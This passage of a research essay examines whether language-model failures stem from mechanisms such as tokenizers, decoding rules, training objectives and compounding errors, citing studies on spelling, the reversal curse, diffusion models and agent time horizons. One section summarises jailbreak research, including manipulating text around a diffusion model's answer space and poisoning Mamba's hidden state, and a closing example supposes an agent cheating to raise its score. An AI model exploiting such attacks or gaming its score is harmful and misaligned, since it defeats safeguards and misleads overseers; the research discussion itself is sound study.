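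A strong objection is that the cases have different causes even though they share a label. In the argument, a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behavior. Under this thin definition, a chatbot that repeats a common error from its training data and an agent that maximizes points both have the wrong goal. But the chatbot's error may come from imitation, and the agent's behavior from its reward. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) notes that some striking failures of language models might be due to intrinsic limits of current architectures and training objectives. A system built on other principles could lack those failures and have different ones. The examples also all come from deep learning, so generalizing from them to every kind of AI is close to what Steel calls simple induction.

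A weaker version of the argument still holds. Every training method now in wide use relies on a measurable proxy for what its designers want, and a system that optimizes the proxy well can depart from what they intended. This reasoning is incentive-level and applies to any kind of network. It gives a reason to expect some misalignment in future systems that learn this way, but not to expect any particular failure. Determining whether a planner will invent facts or resist shutdown still requires finding the cause of each failure separately.

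## Failures caused by tokens, decoding and reading order

Some language model failures are hard to blame on an incentive, because no situation rewards them. A model miscounts the letters in a word, keeps repeating the same sentence, or names an actor's mother correctly but can't name the mother's son. These mistakes matter less than a break-in, but they are easier to study because researchers could replace the suspected part while keeping most of the system the same.

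### Letters and digits

Spelling errors point to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and finds the pair that occurs side by side most often in a large collection of text. It makes that pair a new token, then repeats the count until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rarer words as several.

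GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each piece and looks up the values it has learned for it. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's, so a model can learn this only from text that happens to reveal the spelling. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" has two r's.

Another failure comes from what researchers call glitch tokens. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked one model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". The username was probably common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get its own token, but so rare in the network's training text that the network learned almost nothing about that token. The same failure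 can happen in any kind of network if its developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the network on another.

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change how a number splits into tokens without changing the network. Singh and Strouse did this in *Tokenization counts* (2024) with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. It turns 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. These groups don't line up by place value, because 830 begins at the millions and 118 begins at the ten millions. Adding commas aligns them, since 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 split into groups that match those of 11,831,536. With eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9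 percent.

Number signs and dollar signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas didn't help just because people often write large numbers with them. Separators also add tokens, and each extra token gives the network another round of computation. To test whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse added separators that kept the grouping from the left and, in another test, extra spaces. Neither brought the improvement.

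The errors also depended on where the token boundaries fell. When the sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 percent. In nearly all the failures, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which begins the answer's second token. The number of carries made no clear difference, although more carries make addition harder for people.

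GPT-3.5 could work around the problem when the examples in its prompt showed each number being rewritten with commas before the addition. It then did nearly as well as when it was given numbers with commas, so the network could already add. Current models mostly answer the strawberry question correctly, and those that reason before answering can use a similar workaround. Spelling out the word turns it into single-letter tokens, which are easier to count. Models still receive the word as multi-letter tokens, so mistakes remain most likely when they answer immediately.

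One can also remove the tokenizer. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and groups them into patches of varying length. The paper compares an eight-billion-parameter version with a token-based model of the Llama 3 design, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. On CUTE, a benchmark of tasks with letters and words, the byte model scored 54.1 percent and the token model 27.5 percent. On the spelling task, they scored 99.9 and 1.1 percent. Removing the tokenizer did not lower general performance, as the byte model averaged 61.1 percent on seven ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 60.0 percent for the token model.

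The gain was uneven, though. The byte model correctly inserted a letter into a word 7.6 percent of the time, and the token model 7.5 percent. They also did about equally well at deleting a letter, and the byte model was worse at deleting a word from a sentence. So the tokenizer explains why the token model could not spell, but the editing failures must have another cause.

The developers also argue that more data would not easily make up for the use of tokens, because Llama 3.1 scored only 20.0 percent on CUTE after training on sixteen times as much text. That comparison is weaker because Llama 3.1 scored zero on a subtask about the meaning of words, where the model trained on less text had scored 65. The zero looks more like trouble with the test's format than ignorance of letters.

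These results support a fairly confident forecast that a system that reads characters directly will be able to spell, whatever its other faults, and that a system with an entirely new kind of network will still have trouble with letters if it reads the same tokens.

### Greedy choice, beam search and sampling

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token, but this can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of a sentence and "A" a probability of 0.4. The best continuation after "The" has a probability of 0.3, and the best after "A" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the best sentence starting with "A" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

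Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial sentences at once. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the best n, where n is the beam size. In the example, a beam of two would have found the better sentence. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of searching for the most probable text. Nucleus sampling, a variant, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. This excludes the many tokens that are each very unlikely.

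In open-ended writing, a better search for likely text often produces loops rather than better text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), text from beam search contained far fewer distinct three-token sequences than human writing, and widening the beam did not raise the number. In the paper's printed examples, only sampling and nucleus sampling avoided the repetition, and nucleus sampling came much closer to the style of the human text. The network was the same throughout, so the decoding rule appears to be the cause.

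Beam search looks for text that the model rates as probable. If it returns a loop, the model must have given that loop a high probability, and a decoder that samples at random merely avoids finding it. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of translation by neural networks, distinguishes search errors from model errors. A search error occurs when the decoder misses the translation with the highest score, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation the higher score. Both occur with ordinary decoders, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

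Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two kinds of error by building a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding a token can never raise it. Their program therefore drops any partial translation that is less probable than the most probable complete one it has found, and explores everything else. This is too slow for practical use.

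On 2,169 sentences from an English-German test set, exact search found that the model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of them. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with the usual decoder, beam search, using a beam of ten. Beam search did better because it often failed to find the most probable translation, missing it for 57.7 percent of sentences.

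An empty translation can be more probable than the correct one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the correct translation has 30 tokens and the model gives each a fairly high probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. An empty translation requires only the token that marks the end of the text. If the model gives that token a probability of one in a thousand at the start, the empty translation is more than forty times as probable as the correct one. The effect should be strongest for long sentences, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty.

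Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to repair the search, although the bias toward short output came from the model. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many came out only somewhat longer than that minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length, a common remedy, brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search still did slightly worse than plain beam search on the same sentences.

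Empty translations also appeared in networks of other designs. Exact search returned one for 47.7 percent of sentences with a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, and for 41.2 percent with a convolutional one, which combines neighboring words. With a larger transformer, the figure was 25.8 percent. All of these models learned from human translations to predict one token at a time, so the shared training method is a more likely cause than anything peculiar to transformers. Researchers disagree about what in the training is responsible. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) mentions explanations based on a bias toward short sentences, on the architecture and on the training method, then draws on theories of how people use language to try to explain why small beams work so well.

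Tests with beam search alone would have suggested that the model was reasonable and the decoder imperfect. Improving the decoder showed that the model's own ranking was wrong. For the decoder, the empty translation even has an incentive-level explanation, because it scored highest on the search's objective. An engineer who replaces a weak search with a strong one should therefore expect some old failures to disappear and others, which the weak search had hidden, to appear. This also applies to LeCun's planners, insofar as they search for the best plan according to a learned score.

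### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A model trained on a fact stated in one order may fail to recall it in the reverse order. Changing the tokenizer or the decoder does not fix this failure, which is called the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when a question followed the training order, giving the description and asking for the name, but only 0.1 percent of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. Other facts put the name first in training. When given the description for one of these, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and many paraphrases that kept the same order did not help.

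The failure is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it named the child for only 33 percent of them. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and the company may have trained the model to withhold information about private people. But Llama models without any such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

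The models can work out that B is A when the prompt contains the sentence "A is B". They fail only when they have to recall the fact from training.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace this to the training objective. The probability of two items occurring together can be written in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B).

The products p(A) p(B | A) and p(B) p(A | B) are equal by the rules of probability, but a network can learn one without the other. Training from left to right on "A is B" minimizes −log p(A) − log p(B | A). This loss doesn't include p(A | B), which the network needs to answer the reversed question. A sequence of D tokens has D! possible orders, and ordinary training covers only one.

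To test the idea, Kitouni and colleagues trained small models on artificial pairs of keys and values. Next-token training gave 100 percent accuracy in the forward direction and 0 percent in reverse. Adding copies of the text with every token reversed did not help, because a name of several tokens then comes out backwards. Training a network to fill in a fixed share of hidden tokens gave about 20 percent accuracy in both directions. When the hidden share varied at random between none and all, accuracy was 100 percent both ways. They mostly used a different network design for each objective, which could have confused the comparison, but they report consistent results with one design for all objectives.

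The advantage was smaller on real text. After training on Wikipedia passages, a small next-token model correctly answered 14 percent of forward questions and 4.3 percent of reversed ones. The model with randomly varying masks correctly answered 11 and 7.9 percent, respectively. It had to use the same small network to learn the much harder task of predicting any part of a text from any other part.

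Changes to training can also reduce the failure in models that still write left to right. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained ordinary language models on text in both directions but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence and trained a left-to-right model to write the full one. Its accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities rose from near zero to 45 percent. When they never blanked out the item that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy was 0 on every dataset they tested this way.

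A model can write from left to right and still answer reversed questions if its training sometimes made it predict the earlier item from the later one. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that a fact and its reverse were stored far apart, in some cases about as far apart as unrelated facts. The training seems to have added a second entry for each fact, a more limited fix than teaching the network that the two statements are equivalent.

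### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model takes the idea of filling in blanks much further. In training, the procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the penalty is

L = −E[(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)],

where E is the average over training texts and choices of t, and the sum covers only the hidden tokens. To write an answer, the model starts with nothing but blanks and predicts them all. It keeps some of the predictions, usually those in which it has most confidence, blanks out the others and tries again until no blanks remain.

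LLaDA is the best-known model of this type. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it with eight billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its network is a transformer, as in GPT-4 or Llama, with some adjustments. The main one is that it lacks the mask that stops each position in an ordinary language model from using later positions. LLaDA is therefore a test of changing the training objective and the decoding rule while keeping the type of network largely the same.

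Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by training several models on the same facts in one order only. They included Dream, a diffusion model whose developers took Qwen 2.5, an already trained ordinary language model, and continued training it with masks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the small models of Kitouni and colleagues for comparison.

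| Test | Model | Training objective | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs | Small model | Next token | 100 | 0 |
| Artificial pairs | Small model | Masking at random rates | 100 | 100 |
| Lines of poems | GPT-4o | Next token | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Lines of poems | LLaDA | Masking | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Facts from T-REx, a dataset of relations | Llama 3.1 | Next token | 87.3 | 2.8 |
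| Facts from T-REx | LLaDA | Masking | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Facts from T-REx | Qwen 2.5 | Next token | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Facts from T-REx | Dream | Masking, after next token | 83.0 | 35.0 |

The poem result is less impressive than it may seem. LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are close mainly because it did much worse than GPT-4o in the forward direction, and its lead in reverse is only about eight points. T-REx provides a better comparison, since all four models could answer most forward questions and only the diffusion models could answer many reversed ones. The most informative comparison is between Qwen 2.5 and Dream, which began with the same weights. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream trails LLaDA because it retains some of its original left-to-right bias, though they didn't test this.

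They also argue that masking cannot be the whole explanation. If the training sentence is "A is B", hiding A teaches the network to predict A on the left from B on the right. The reversed question has B on the left and asks for A on the right, an order that never occurred in training. Something in the network must therefore transfer what it learned from one order to the other.

The mechanism behind this has been worked out for a one-layer network. The evidence that a visible B gives for A at a blank position is α · Y, where Y measures how strongly B suggests A and α measures how much the blank position attends to B. Hiding A during training raises Y. In most modern transformers, information about position enters only through α, so the model can still use the stored Y when the order changes, provided the blank position still attends enough to B. Ordinary training on the same sentence instead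 raises the number that measures how strongly A suggests B, and leaves Y unchanged.

This predicts that the treatment of position should matter even if the objective stays the same, and it does. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on sequences of ten tokens with three methods of representing position. All of them learned the forward direction almost perfectly. Accuracy in reverse was 11.5 percent with a method that mixes position into the stored evidence, 43.1 percent with the method that LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8 percent with one that makes attention depend on distance. A one-layer model with next-token training scored 0 percent. The reversal curse therefore depends on both the objective, which determines whether the network learns the needed association at all, and the network's design, which affects whether it can use that association in a new position.

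He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, dispute that diffusion models have escaped the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on sentences of the form "A's parent is B". It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7 percent and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9 percent. These drops are large, but far from the near-total failure of ordinary models. LLaDA also scored only 24.5 percent on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B given A, as in training. Changing the wording alone lowered its accuracy as much as reversing the question did, so part of what looks like a reversal curse in LLaDA is probably a more general difficulty with unfamiliar phrasing.

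### Safety failures in diffusion and state-space models

The reversal curse weakened when the objective changed, but more serious failures have mostly persisted. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared how often diffusion models and ordinary language models state invented facts. Of the factual questions each model tried to answer, Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model, got 89.1 percent wrong, and Dream, a diffusion model, got 92.5 percent wrong. When asked about things that don't exist, Qwen 2.5 answered as if they did 94.1 percent of the time, and Dream 98.5 percent. These high rates are for base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

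LLaDA was wrong 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.9 percent for Llama 3. Some of that gap may come from training data rather than diffusion, because Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, which gave Llama 3 more chances to learn the answers. The comparison of Dream with Qwen 2.5 is fairer and shows a small difference.

Diffusion also introduced new failures. Dream sometimes drifted into an unrelated math problem or coding tutorial. Guo and Tan think this happens when the model commits to a common word far ahead in the answer and then has to write something that leads up to it. Current diffusion models generally can't change a word once they have committed to it, so an early mistake can still spoil the rest of the answer, as it can in ordinary models.

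Researchers have also tested diffusion models against adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) reports that four diffusion models resisted existing adversarial prompts about as well as two strong autoregressive models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) finds diffusion models more robust than autoregressive ones and attributes this to the way they repeatedly revise the whole answer, but also describes a weakness that depends on the surrounding context.

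In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of weakness in four diffusion models. The models gave harmful answers to at most 3 percent of plain harmful requests, but to far more when the researchers manipulated the text around the space for the answer. Even a warning about the harm raised the rate when it came after that space. Ordinary refusal training concentrates on the first words of an answer, which suits a model that writes from left to right better than one that can fill in the end first. Mo and colleagues did not run the same test on autoregressive models, so their results don't establish which type is safer overall.

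State-space models use a different network from transformers but the same training objective. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its input, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that interfere with this summary. It compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text to predict the next token. The two models are well matched for finding weaknesses that come from the network, but comparing them cannot reveal much about refusals because neither was trained to refuse.

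Shared training data may explain why models with different architectures give in to adversarial prompts and invent facts, as it may for adversarial images, so this evidence does not show that these failures are independent of architecture. LLaDA's developers selected its web text much as others do, and they taught it to follow instructions with examples of good answers, using a procedure they describe as standard. Dream inherited what Qwen 2.5 had learned. If a model can be talked into a harmful answer because people in its training text can be talked into things, a diffusion model trained on similar text should have the same weakness. The same would be true if the cause were a reward for being helpful that outweighs the penalty for doing harm.

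LLaDA and Llama 3.1 received the same T-REx facts in the same order, and only LLaDA could reverse many of them, so the order of the facts in the text cannot be enough by itself to cause the reversal curse. Failures on adversarial prompts are harder to interpret because both kinds of model fail to some degree, and no comparable result exists.

A better experiment would vary the text as well as the objective. Nie and colleagues have already built part of it. To compare general abilities, they trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with one billion parameters, using the same network design and data. Someone could give both models the same training to refuse harmful requests, then do the same with another pair trained on text without stories of persuasion and deceit. If all four models complied with harmful requests equally often, neither the objective nor that part of the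 text would be a good explanation. If only the pair trained on the ordinary text complied, the cause would be the training text, and a model with a new architecture would have the same failure if it were trained on that text.

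## Errors that build up over long outputs

A mistake that would hardly matter in a short answer may ruin a long one. Since 2023 LeCun has argued that this dooms autoregressive language models. Each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If that chance is e for every token and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability

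P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.01 of being wrong, an output of n = 500 tokens has about a 0.7 percent chance of containing no errors. This is a mechanism-level explanation because it attributes the failure to the way the model writes. If it is right, a system that doesn't write token by token should avoid the problem.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that errors are independent, that every token has the same error rate, and that every error is permanent. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

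### Whether token errors are independent, constant and permanent

Token errors are not independent. If a model names the wrong city early in an answer, later sentences tend to be consistent with that mistake, so errors occur in groups. For a given average error rate, this grouping makes a flawless answer more likely. At a 1 percent error rate, a 500-token answer contains five wrong tokens on average. If errors come in runs of ten, there is an average of half a run per answer, and about 60 percent of answers contain no errors. The flawed answers are worse, though, because each contains a long stretch of fluent but wrong text.

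The error rate also varies from token to token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely settle. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context.

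Separating key tokens from the rest does not by itself make long answers more reliable. Suppose 45 of 500 tokens are key and all the errors fall on them. An average error rate of 1 percent then becomes 11 percent for key tokens, and the chance of a flawless answer is about 0.5 percent, slightly worse than before. The predicted improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If an answer needs ten key decisions whatever its length, and each goes wrong 2 percent of the time, the chance of getting them all right stays near 82 percent. But Arbuzov and colleagues have not measured how the number of key tokens grows, and they call their framework a synthesis, not a derivation. If key tokens made up 9 percent of texts of every length, the chance of a flawless answer would still fall exponentially with length.

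Older evidence also suggests that errors can grow faster than the formula implies. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) examined how much two small GPT-2 models misjudged the probability of whole sentences. As sentences got longer, the misjudgment grew by more than the sum of the average errors per token.

An ordinary autoregressive model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and do it again, and in a math problem or a program usually only the final result counts. Some recent work still treats errors as permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back its own early mistakes.

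A small chance of recovery changes the long-run result completely. Suppose a model that is on course goes off course with probability e at each token, and a model that is off course returns with probability r. In a long answer, the chance of being on course settles at

r / (e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, this is 83 percent, and a longer answer doesn't lower it further. With r = 0, it falls to zero, as in LeCun's formula.

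Methods outside the network can also help a model recover from errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats snowballing errors as a weakness in how a trained model produces text, and suggests a wrapper that checks for an error, backtracks and tries a different step. A cruder method is to have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a set of school math problems. Repeated answering works when the attempts go wrong in different ways, but it can't help a model that lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

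### The same problem in imitation learning

Robotics researchers analyzed compounding errors long before chatbots. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions in the situations the expert met. For example, a program that learns to drive from a good driver mostly sees examples of driving near the middle of the lane. If a small error takes it toward the edge, it has few examples to go by and is more likely to err again.

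Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, and a bad step costs at most 1. The first error may come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the learner then fails at every step that remains. The extra cost is therefore at most

ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 ≤ ε·T².

Making a task ten times as long can multiply the loss from errors by a hundred. If errors had no effect on later situations, that loss would be only ε·T, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps.

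A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far and drives again. This gives it examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. In a racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however much data it had, while one trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

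With DAgger the bound is roughly u·ε·T, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one error can add to later costs. The bound grows in proportion to T only if u stays small as T grows. This is possible when the learner can recover from errors, as when a car steers back from the edge of its lane. If one error ruins every later step, u is as large as T and the bound again grows with T².

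Pretraining a language model is imitation learning in this sense, and the trained model must then continue text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes an early remedy, which is to sometimes feed the model its own predictions during training. Reinforcement learning goes further and, like DAgger, trains the learner in situations it created itself, though with a score instead of an expert's corrections.

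### World models that run on their own predictions

A world model has the same difficulty when it predicts more than one step ahead, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Let d_t be the distance between the predicted and the true state after t steps. Let δ be the largest error the model adds in one step, and L the most by which the real system can stretch a difference between two states in one step. Then

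d_(t+1) ≤ δ + L·d_t.

With δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and about 12 if L is 1.1. L is low for a ball settling into a bowl, because balls released from slightly different places end up together, and high for a pole balanced on its end.

Nathan Lambert and colleagues studied such errors in simulated and real systems in 2022. They varied the system, the data collection and the model training, and found that the system's dynamics most affected the size and shape of long-range errors. A better network can reduce δ, but it cannot change how sensitive the world is to small differences.

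One response is to predict only a short way ahead, which can make a world model very useful even if its long-range predictions are poor. Michael Janner and colleagues (2019) started each imagined sequence from a state the agent had really visited and ran the world model for only a few steps, or just one on some tasks. The agent then learned from these sequences. On a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

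LeCun's planner has a similar safeguard. Each new observation replaces the state it had predicted, so errors don't build up as it acts. But choosing a good first action toward a distant goal still requires a long prediction, which LeCun proposes to handle with hierarchical planning. To get from New York to Paris, a traveler first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then plans how to find a taxi, and never plans the whole trip as muscle movements. A plan with fewer, coarser steps has fewer chances for error, but LeCun said in the same interview that nobody knows how to train a system to learn the right levels of planning.

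LeCun's world models also predict an abstract representation of a scene, not its pixels, as he explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. They can leave out what no one could predict, such as the texture of a carpet outside the frame. That may well lower δ, but the planner still has to feed each predicted representation back in to obtain the next. Compounding error comes from repeated prediction, so it carries over from text to planners. (Planners can also make matters worse by seeking out the plans about which their model is most wrong.)

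### How long a task current models can complete

LeCun's formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has even odds of completing a 69-step task, and raising the accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can make tasks ten times as long feasible.

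Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without working notes, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting every one of the first 15 turns right. Accuracy at individual turns fell as the task went on.

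Either the length of the record or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were still almost always right when the record had no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. The instructions and the correct answers were the same throughout, so this is good evidence for a mechanism-level explanation.

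Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue the pattern. Or they may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning rarely refers to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation without excluding the first. Either way, the reasoning models still generate one token at a time, so autoregressive generation is not enough to produce the failure.

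Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it, but GPT-5 managed 2,176 when it used reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

METR measures length on more realistic work, mostly in software. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve has the form

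P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. It was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

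The 27 hours are the time a person would take. The agent may need much less time but still write a lot of text. If it wrote 500,000 tokens and a single error made the task fail, it would need an error rate of about one in 720,000 tokens to have a 50 percent chance of success. More plausibly, agents make many mistakes and fix them, for example by running a program and reading the error message. An error rate of 1 percent with no recovery therefore describes these systems poorly, although LeCun's arithmetic is correct.

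A constant error rate might still hold over larger units than tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's early results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's proposal, since the longer tasks have 15 times as many minutes in which to fail.

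The exact horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. But people differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the newest figure, 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

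### Random errors and systematic errors

Success rates don't show whether an agent's failures have anything in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

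On science questions and coding tasks, the random share of error was larger where models reasoned longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions call for longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though the results were quite noisy.

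In a setup similar to the world models above, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let them continue from their own steps. Variance, the random part of the error, made up a larger share of it with each step. Larger networks reduced bias, the systematic part, faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. On science questions, averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

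Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction depends on their choice of tasks, where they say the stated objective matched the intended one.

Random and systematic failures need different explanations. An incentive favors some results over others, so it should push repeated attempts in the same direction. If an agent's failures vary randomly, with files deleted in one run and a wrong number reported in the next, they serve no common objective, and the explanation has to cover where the noise enters and why nothing corrects it. A consistent failure could come from either an incentive or a mechanism. For example, GPT-3.5 kept missing the fourth digit of long sums because of its tokenizer, though no reward favored that mistake.

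The random share alone can mislead, however, when a failure is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 5 percent of its runs, always to raise its score. If cheating counts as 1 and honest work as 0, with 0 as the target, bias² is 0.05², or 0.0025, and variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. So 95 percent of the error counts as random, even though the agent always cheats for the same reason. Comparing the failures with one another to see whether they lead to the same result is more informative. The runs also have to be independent. The Hugging Face agents acted very consistently, but they were reading one another's messages, so they can't count as hundreds of separate trials.

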